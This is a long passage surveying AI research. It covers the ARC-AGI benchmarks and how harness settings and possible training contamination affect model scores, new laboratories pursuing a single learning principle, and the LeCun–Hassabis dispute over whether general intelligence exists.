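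No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly. ARC is designed to give every solver the same small amount of prior knowledge and experience, so that differences in score mostly reflect the ability to learn.

### Core knowledge and a grid puzzle

The prior knowledge comes from *core knowledge*, a theory in developmental psychology. According to this theory, babies and many animals expect objects to hold together and to affect one another only by contact, and expect some things to pursue goals. They also have a basic sense of small numbers and of shapes and positions. ARC puzzles are meant to need only these ideas, so they contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things.

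Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, "before" and "after". The solver gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the matching "after" grid exactly. In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A one-row version might look like this, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
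| Second example | B · · R | B R · · |
| Test | · B · · · R R · | ? |

The rule "move red three cells to the right" fits the first example but not the second. Both examples fit "put one red cell beside the blue one and erase the rest". But someone who sees the two red cells in the test as a single object will slide the whole object left until it touches the blue cell, giving · B R R · · · ·. The examples allow either answer, but people slide the whole object because they expect objects to keep their shape, which is the kind of assumption Chollet wanted a machine to share.

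The original set had 1,000 puzzles, mostly designed by hand, 200 of them secret. Chollet expected a successful solver to use *program synthesis*, in which a computer writes a short program for each puzzle and checks it against the examples. He thought such a solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but warned that this was "highly speculative". In 1973 Newell had similarly hoped that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities. Chollet said that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict anything outside the test.

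### The static puzzles, 2019–2026

For years, larger language models made little progress on the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Programs made for the contest did better. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the best entry had reached 53.5% by training a neural network further on each puzzle's examples before answering.

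In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles, but Chollet called the result a surprising advance in adapting to new tasks. The breakthrough came when models began to do more work on each new problem, which supports the part of his theory that said storing more knowledge would not be enough.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but more complicated rules. People take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet runs with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, holds an annual contest in which programs must run offline on limited hardware. The best entry in 2025 scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% and three other teams also passed 85%. Commercial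 models, which do not face the contest's hardware limits, had reached similar scores earlier. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

By then it was doubtful whether the puzzles were still new to the leading models. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received puzzles as grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's own colour code. The foundation suspects that models had trained, intentionally or not, on very large numbers of similar puzzles. A laboratory can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successes. After millions of rounds, the model may have practised on a puzzle that closely resembles a secret one.

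### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by experimenting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 secret ones, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for the contest. The secret games are harder and use different ideas from the public ones.

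The score depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time. For each level, the foundation divides the human number of actions by the machine's and squares the result. If the human figure is 10, a machine that also takes 10 actions gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. A small bonus for beating the human figure can make up for levels where the machine needs more actions than people, but the score for a game can't exceed 100%.

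The human figure for each level is strict because it comes only from people who finished that level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation takes the middle finisher by efficiency, or the less efficient of the middle two. When the foundation says people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten completed each one. OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

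When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, far below its 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small showed a similar gap, scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. These gaps would be surprising if the two tests measured the same ability, though a steep scoring rule can turn a moderate weakness into a score near zero.

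### What the model could remember

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed part of the low score on two problems with the harness, the software around the model. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. For example, if the model had worked out that touching a yellow square opens a door but hadn't included this in its short visible reply, it had to discover it again on the next move. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters.

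OpenAI changed two settings. One preserved the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called *compaction*, summarised a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI pointed out that its commercial products use the same settings and that it trains its models to work with them.

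The foundation kept its harness plain because it did not want to give a model credit for the intelligence of the harness's designers. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such a harness may contain its designers' ideas about how to win.

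OpenAI's settings do not raise the same problem, because they contain no advice about games. They only let the model keep its own reasoning, as the human testers could. By September the foundation was publishing scores for two kinds of harness. The *standard* one lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long records.

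| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, 81.2%, according to Faisal.

GPT-6 Astra's standard score of 62.7% could mean that it finished every level with about a quarter more actions than people needed, or that it played some games perfectly and got stuck in others. The costs suggest that thinking more before each move reduces the number of moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.6% for $48,000 when set to think a moderate amount, and 62.7% for $26,000 when set to think as much as possible. With the adapter, its best run cost $19,000, or about $340 a game.

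The harness therefore accounts for a large part of the score, but not for most of the progress during 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with the same two settings, on easier games than those GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered five weeks later.

The boundary between a model and its harness is also unclear. The foundation predicted in March that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their models, as they had done with step-by-step reasoning. If these systems have a core of intelligence, it may be a network combined with a way to store its conclusions, since neither does nearly as well alone.

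### Whether ARC isolated a core

The simplest interpretation is that general-purpose models acquired the ability Chollet wanted to measure. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels in secret games that came without instructions. ARC Prize reports that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. This resembles the program synthesis that Chollet expected to be necessary, but a language model did it without a separate engine for writing programs.

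These results are hard to reconcile with Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, whose latest edition predates them. It describes a language model as a static database of patterns and small programs, "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. The games were meant to have no such equivalent. Companies could have trained their models on thousands of invented games in the same style, as the foundation believes happened with the puzzles, and the scores alone cannot show whether they did. But the secret games were designed to differ from the public ones, so models trained on practice games would still have had to generalise a good deal.

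Outside researchers cannot easily check this, because the foundation does not release the secret games for general academic use. For example, *Schema* (2026) presents a system that writes programs to model unfamiliar games, but it covers only the 25 public ones. The foundation warns against treating scores on the public games as a measure of progress towards AGI.

The static puzzles almost certainly did not isolate a core of general intelligence. A network with about seven million parameters, described in a paper that won one of the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards, solved around 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard. Both networks are smaller than the smallest GPT-2, and nobody would call them generally intelligent. A general learner should do well on the puzzles, but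 a system can do well on many of them without being a general learner.

The contest entries give conflicting evidence on whether success takes one good idea or many. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the puzzles and 75.56% on the games on the public leaderboards. In the games, its agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves and save what they learn in files. Frieder says the result came from many complementary choices, "not from any single component". However, several of those choices, such as storing each of the model's numbers in three bits, helped fit a large model onto limited hardware and have little to do with the nature of intelligence.

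Earlier in 2026, Tufa Labs, which went on to win that year's games contest with 72.56%, reported findings closer to Sutton's bitter lesson. According to ARC Prize, it kept its harness light and general, found that hand-made tools hurt performance, and credited its gains to better underlying models and their ability to interpret images.

A high score doesn't settle the question under Chollet's own formula either. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in the game, but not what it learned before the game started. A language model begins with far more knowledge than a child. The formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task, and nobody knows how much of a model's training is relevant to an unfamiliar game. If very little of it is, GPT-6 Astra is an excellent learner, but if the model had already learned thousands of strategies that happened to fit, its score owes more to prior knowledge.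 The same uncertainty applies to people, since evolution and years of play have prepared them too.

### Chollet's next test and his laboratory

Chollet and his colleagues now define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. They design each version of ARC to expose the remaining gap between AI and people, and accept that this means changing the target. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 little more than one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of familiar ones.

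That plan fits the view in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, whose benchmark Chollet designed. According to the paper, reasoning models can automate a field when they know enough about it and can check their answers exactly, but they still fall well short of the efficient adaptation behind "paradigm-shifting innovation". The mathematical results of 2026 fit the claim about automation, because a computer can check a proof. But some of the proofs seem to contain new ideas, which casts doubt on the claim about innovation. A good test of invention would have to specify in advance what counts as a new idea, or its designers could dismiss every success as recombination.

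Writing for ARC Prize (2025), Knoop suggested that the core might be refinement, in which a system repeatedly proposes an answer, checks it and improves it. He declared that "refinement is intelligence", though he added that AGI still needed new ideas. Refinement needs something to propose the first answer and something to judge it, and in the successful systems a large trained model usually does much of that work.

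Chollet and Knoop founded a laboratory, Ndea, in January 2025 to build AGI by combining program synthesis with deep learning. A program that fits a handful of examples can generalise well, but there are too many possible programs to try them all. Ndea wants a neural network to suggest which ones are worth trying, as an experienced programmer might. This guided search is meant to be the core of general intelligence and to learn from a few examples instead of enormous amounts of data. Ndea hopes to use it to speed up scientific discovery.

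Case and Danger, who work outside Ndea, tested how far program search can go without a neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, while the network alone had won with 24.03%. The two scores may come from different sets of secret puzzles, but they are some evidence that the methods complement each other.

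Ndea has an explicit aim and committed people, but it is not yet known for a system that learns unfamiliar tasks better than large language models do. Those models have reached the top of all three of Chollet's tests through an approach he had considered a dead end.

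## New laboratories built on a single learning principle

Ndea is one of several new companies whose founders think today's models lack a basic principle of learning, and that more data and computing power will not make up for it. Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence grew out of reinforcement learning, and their founders, Rich Sutton and David Silver, share a theory of where intelligence comes from. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, who was on the Toronto team that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, bases his argument on how much better people generalise than models do.

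### A single reward

The theory dates from 2021, when Silver and Sutton both worked at DeepMind. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve the single purpose of collecting as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step.

"Reward is enough" argues that even a simple goal can require many abilities in a world as complex as the natural one. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. Even an agent with a pointless goal, such as earning a point for every round pebble it collects, might have to learn about tides, invent quarrying tools and eventually run a company. If almost any goal in a rich world demands almost every ability, researchers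 don't need to design perception, memory and language separately.

Silver and colleagues then conjectured that an agent with a powerful enough learning procedure could acquire these abilities by trial and error. Their best evidence was AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Its reward was 0 until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go, which earlier Go programmers had worked on one at a time and struggled to combine. It learned a different set of skills in chess by the same method.

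Only the conjecture about learning proposes a core of general intelligence. Silver and colleagues did not specify how the agent works inside, so a mind made of a thousand special-purpose modules could maximise reward. They also gave no guarantee about how much experience the learning would take. If an agent is rewarded for collecting pebbles and starts by moving at random, it will pick up a few but may never discover quarrying. The researchers suggest that reproductive success was the reward that drove natural intelligence, but evolution needed billions of years.

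Some critics thought the hypothesis was too easy to defend. According to TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), it is "so vague as to be almost meaningless", and its supporters repeat that reward is enough without giving specific evidence. This is a fair criticism of the claim that reward explains existing abilities, because one can think of a reward that almost any behaviour would maximise. It is less fair to the conjecture, which a company can test by trying to build the agent.

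In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) compared the hypothesis to radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison and pointed out that their agents, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, can build and use internal states.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) raise a more technical objection to expressing reward as a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, they argue that a mind has to balance conflicting goals, and that adding them up with fixed weights can rule out a good compromise. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a safe route that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or a middle route that scores 4 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, the middle route scores 4 and at least one of the other routes scores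 5 or more. The middle route would win if the designer instead made the reward equal to the lower of the two scores. But the designer has to know the right trade-off in advance, and a robot that has only seen the combined number has little information to help it adapt if the trade-off changes.

Vamplew and colleagues add that although evolution had one measure of success, it produced animals with many separate drives. For salt alone, an animal has taste receptors, signals from the body after eating, and sensors for the concentration of the blood. If Vamplew and colleagues are right, learning could still be based on reward, but with a list of rewards instead of a single number.

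Reinforcement learning has also had a success outside computing. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto described *temporal difference learning*, in which a learner corrects each prediction using its own next prediction instead of waiting for the final outcome. If a chess program gives itself a 60% chance of winning and one move later only 30%, it can immediately lower its estimate for the earlier position, say to 57%. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, people realised only years later that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm. This comes close to the surprising confirmation that Lakatos asked for, though dopamine is only one of the brain's systems.

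### From human data to experience

By 2025 language models, which learn mostly by imitating people, had become far more general than any game-playing agent. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accepted that reinforcement learning had mastered simulations with clear rewards but had not moved beyond them to open-ended problems. Language models did so by learning from human writing, and most of the field adopted that approach. Silver and Sutton thought the field had lost systems' ability to discover their own knowledge as a result. Human writing does not contain theorems that nobody has proved, and they thought the supply of useful text was running out.

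They want an agent to have one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot has short conversations and carries little from one to the next. The agent would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as words. It would plan with a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and might think in an internal language more efficient than English.

Most of all, they want an agent's rewards to come from the results of its actions. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it will only reward recipes that sound good to an expert, which limits what the agent can learn. If people eat the cake and report whether they liked it, the agent can discover a good recipe that no expert would have approved.

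Silver and Sutton moved away from one fixed reward and suggested that a neural network could combine many measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust the mixture when the user is dissatisfied. This partly answers Vamplew and colleagues, because the reward can now change with the goal.

Their leading example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It first learned from about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to identify which ones worked.

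The essay's forecast has held up fairly well. Leading laboratories now train their models extensively by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and Transformer credits this with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. However, they did so by adding reinforcement learning to language models, whereas Silver and Sutton have since founded companies that take a different approach.

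### Oak Lab and the big world

In 2025 Silver and Sutton thought existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. Sutton has since become less satisfied with it. On 13 July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab. Sutton considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "a thorough reworking" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

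Sutton and Javed start from the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can never learn everything in advance, so it has to keep updating rough approximations. For example, a delivery robot that can remember only ten of a city's 10,000 streets will be lost almost everywhere if it stops learning after the first ten. With the same memory, it can find its way all day by relearning the streets around it as it moves, even though the city never changes. Wang designed NARS around a similar shortage of knowledge and memory.

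Language models take nearly the opposite approach. They learn as much as possible about the world during training, and then their parameters stop changing. They can still adapt by keeping notes, which is how the leading models worked out unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3. Those games take far less time than a job or an education, so they don't show whether notes can replace learning over months or years.

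Sutton believes that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Nobody can measure such a fraction, so the estimate mainly shows how much he thinks is missing.

Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022. Together, those chips can draw 17,500 watts. Oak Lab's agent would have to use nearly 900 times less power, and it would have to learn as well as answer questions. According to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Cole, 2026), the lab's algorithms learn from events as they happen, without storing or replaying data.

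### Networks that stop learning

The best evidence for Oak Lab's approach predates the company. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and four colleagues at the University of Alberta published *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* in Nature. They turned ImageNet into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 images to distinguish two kinds of object, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to a new pair. They reset the output layer for each task, while the rest of the network kept what it had learned.

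Accuracy reached 89% on an early task but fell to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a simple network with no hidden layers. The later pairs were no harder, so the network must have become worse at learning. Part of the reason is that some units, the network's artificial neurons, stop responding to anything. A new network's random connections give it a wide variety of units to build on, and ordinary training gradually reduces that variety.

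*Continual backpropagation* reintroduces random connections throughout training by resetting a tiny fraction of the network's lowest-scoring units. A unit's score is a running measure of its activity multiplied by the total strength of its outgoing connections. If that total is 1.5, a unit with an activity of 2 scores 3, and one with an activity of 0.1 scores 0.15. Each reset unit gets new random incoming connections and outgoing connections of zero, so it affects nothing until it has learned something useful. For a while after a reset, the program won't reset the same unit again. In a layer of 1,000 units, a rate of one in 10,000 per step means one reset every ten steps. With this addition, the network stayed accurate through 5,000 tasks.

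In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation eliminated the gap.

These networks were tiny by the standards of language models, and simpler remedies, such as steadily shrinking the connections and adding a little noise, also helped considerably. The study tested whether a network can keep learning, not whether it remembers what it learned earlier. The researchers did not retest the network on earlier pairs of objects, and in the second experiment they kept the earlier examples in the training data. Sutton thinks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old, is "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but these experiments do not demonstrate a cure.

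### OaK, an agent that sets its own problems

Continual backpropagation would be one component of OaK (Options and Knowledge), the design for a complete agent that Sutton presented in talks in 2025. An *option* is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches a door. Every part of OaK learns all the time, and each connection has its own learning speed, which the agent also learns. The agent builds its abilities by repeating five steps, which a parcel-carrying robot can illustrate.

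1. The agent constructs a *feature*, a pattern in its experience that may be worth noticing. The robot might learn to detect that a door is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about without giving up too much of its ordinary reward.
3. By trial and error, it learns an option that achieves the subtask, in this case a way of opening doors.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
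5. It plans with these models. The robot can now think in terms of opening a door and taking a lift, where before it could only consider single movements of its motors.

Planning shows which features are useful. The agent keeps those, drops others, and combines the ones it kept into more abstract features for the next round. The General Problem Solver also worked through subgoals, but its users had to supply the operators and rank the differences. If OaK worked, an agent would invent both the operators and the ranking for itself, in any subject, which makes the design a candidate for a core of general intelligence.

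OaK was still a plan when Sutton presented it. It needs deep networks that can learn continually without losing plasticity, and a reliable way to invent good features, but neither was ready. Oak Lab was in its earliest stages in July and is not yet known for any results of its own.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes the round as the largest seed investment ever in Europe.

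Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that would acquire everything from motor skills to scientific discoveries through its own experience. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it would have no pre-training and no human examples to imitate. Their firm, Sequoia Capital, co-led the investment, so their enthusiasm is not evidence that the plan is working.

The plan extends a result from Go. Huang and Lin put AlphaGo's Elo rating at about 3,700 and that of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, at more than 5,000. A player rated 1,300 points lower should win about one game in 1,800.

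Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and self-play always provides an opponent of the right strength. Most subjects offer neither advantage. Ineffable's agent would learn "in a world built to teach it", as Huang and Lin put it, but people have to build that world, and some of their knowledge will enter through its design. Agents that invented their own language would also have to learn ours before they could explain a discovery to people.

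By September, six "cofounders" had joined Silver. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with him on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will lead the work on reinforcement learning. Oh was also the lead author of a 2025 DeepMind study in Nature, in which a program developed its own reinforcement learning rule. The program adjusted the rule based on how well agents using it learned in many environments. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules on Atari games and also worked well on games not used to develop it. If this approach goes further, a program may be able to discover the missing principle.

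In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company still had no product. It is also not yet known for a scientific result, and the successes its investors cite all come from Silver's years at DeepMind.

### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever made his case in a November interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), by imagining two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then on variations of those.

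He also suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. This could explain why a model of that time might score highly on hard tests, yet fix one bug by introducing a second, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

Sutskever accepts that evolution has given people a head start in abilities such as vision, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn even these subjects from little data, he reasons, they probably have a better general way of learning. This is one of the stronger arguments for a kernel, because nobody could have inherited a special module for either subject.

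But people invented mathematics and programming languages, and presumably shaped them to suit the abilities they already had. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human world. Later results have also weakened Sutskever's premise. Ten months after the interview, GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median human tester, though it had far more prior training than any person.

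Sutskever discussed one possible ingredient, a *value function*, which estimates how well things are going before the outcome is known. With one, a model that gives up on an approach after 1,000 steps could immediately learn not to try it again. He thinks emotions may play this role in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever would not describe his main idea for improving generalisation, because researchers at competing companies no longer discuss such ideas freely.

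He had co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion. At the time of the interview it had no product and had published no research on its method. Outsiders could not tell whether it was looking for one principle or several, so they could not judge its progress.

### Whether anyone needs a new principle

The leading companies' models learn from both imitation and experience. Training on text solves much of the pebble collector's problem, because a model that has read about quarries does not have to discover them by moving at random. Ineffable plans to start from nothing, giving up that advantage in the hope of avoiding human mistakes and limits.

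Transformer points out a weakness in the combined method. Trial and error works best for these models when a task has a clearly correct answer, and most of their knowledge still comes from human text. Animals learn even when it is hard to tell which action earned the reward. Silver and Sutton can fairly argue that nobody has solved this part of the problem.

Large companies can also adopt other people's ideas. Continual backpropagation is a small change to an ordinary training program, and its inventors have published it. If it worked for very large models, OpenAI or Google could adopt it quickly. OpenAI has already hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. People outside the new laboratories also think big ideas may still be missing. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gives a roughly 50% chance that one or two are.

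The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that a missing principle might not delay AGI much. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *a* years a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. No breakthrough as large as the transformer had appeared in the nine years since its introduction, so the rule gives a 50% chance that the next one arrives within nine years and a 25% chance that it arrives within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 16 years ago, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. He expects that if scaling stalled, the big laboratories would spend a few months trying existing proposals and then continue with whichever worked.

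The rule is very crude because it uses a single interval and doesn't account for how hard the remaining problem is. Alexander's argument is also about timing rather than whether a kernel exists. Even if Sutton were right that something fundamental is missing, the argument would still give a reason to doubt that small laboratories will keep a lead.

The continuing achievements of existing systems are better evidence that no new principle is needed. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that imitating people probably could not lead to superhuman ability in many important subjects. That may still be true of imitation alone, but imitation followed by reinforcement learning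 has achieved a great deal in mathematics.

These successes do not refute the new laboratories' other claims. A model can prove a famous theorem and still need thousands of times more text than a child, use far more power than a brain, and have fixed parameters once training ends. People who care only about what AI can do may regard these as engineering problems, but for those looking for the principle behind human learning, they are the main evidence that nobody has found it. Marblestone also raised the possibility that language models will do the research and discover the better learning method themselves, though he doubts this will happen soon.

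### What the money buys

Large investments in these laboratories are weak evidence that their theories are correct. If success would make Ineffable worth $1 trillion, a one-in-200 chance of success is enough to justify its $5 billion valuation. Investors are also paying for a team that a larger company might want to hire. The same wave of funding has gone to laboratories with quite different theories of the one thing AI is missing, though these theories can't all be right. For example, more than $1 billion went to Yann LeCun's company, which builds models of how the world works.

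The money does allow a much better trial than NARS or the earlier searches ever had. A convincing result for Ineffable would be a single agent that learned several unrelated subjects from scratch, with no human examples and no redesign between subjects. Oak Lab would need to show a large network that learns for months, remembers what it learned at the beginning, and does better than a fixed model with a good set of notes.

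## LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist for about twelve years, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans.

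Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. LeCun had expressed his view before. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses a talk he gave in Paris in February 2025, where he preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI).

LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly about vocabulary. In an interview with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". He thought this would first take "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and Hassabis similarly said at Davos in January that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" (Fortune, 2026). But they also disagree about how much a human mind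 can learn, which bears on whether a core of general intelligence exists.

### Evolution and chess

LeCun and three colleagues set out the full argument in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They begin with evolution, which shaped people for survival in the physical world. Walking and seeing feel easy to us, and chess feels hard, because our ancestors' lives depended on walking and seeing but not on chess. Computers handle chess more easily than walking or seeing, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. They take this as a sign that we mistake our own speciality for generality.

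Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, to answer the possible objection that people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Carlsen loses to ordinary software, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun told Manyika that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess. He says they lose because the brain's memory is too small to follow many lines of play at once.

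Hassabis, by contrast, took chess as evidence of general intelligence. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

The chess example shows how far the best human performance falls below what is possible, but generality depends on how many different things a system can learn. A pocket calculator is better than any person at long division, but it is not more general. Useful tasks that people cannot learn at all would be better evidence for LeCun's view. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats do far better than people, though some blind people have learned to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes.

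### Turing machines and finite brains

Researchers usually use "universal intelligence" to mean Legg and Hutter's measure, which averages an agent's performance over every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis was defending a weaker idea. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that the architecture of a general system is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

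A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. With the right rules, it can carry out any calculation that a computer can. A person with a pencil, endless paper and endless patience could follow the same rules, and so could carry out the same calculations.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it would make little difference if they were, because real people have limited memory, time and attention and can therefore handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". LeCun had made this point years before on Lex Fridman's podcast. In the AI Podcast Clips excerpt *Yann LeCun*, he discusses Boolean functions, which give a yes or no answer for every combination of yes-or-no inputs.

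LeCun is certainly right about the numbers. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible black-and-white pictures of ten pixels by ten. A rule for sorting them into two groups has to label each one. If the labels follow no pattern, writing the rule down takes about 10^30 bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. Almost all possible rules have no pattern, so no brain could learn them.

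But no other finite system could learn them either, and nobody would want to. If being general required learning them, nothing could be general, and the word would be useless for comparing a person with a bat or a chess program.

Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Running a program is much easier than working out from experience which program is needed. So it matters more how well a system can learn real-world tasks with realistic amounts of time and data.

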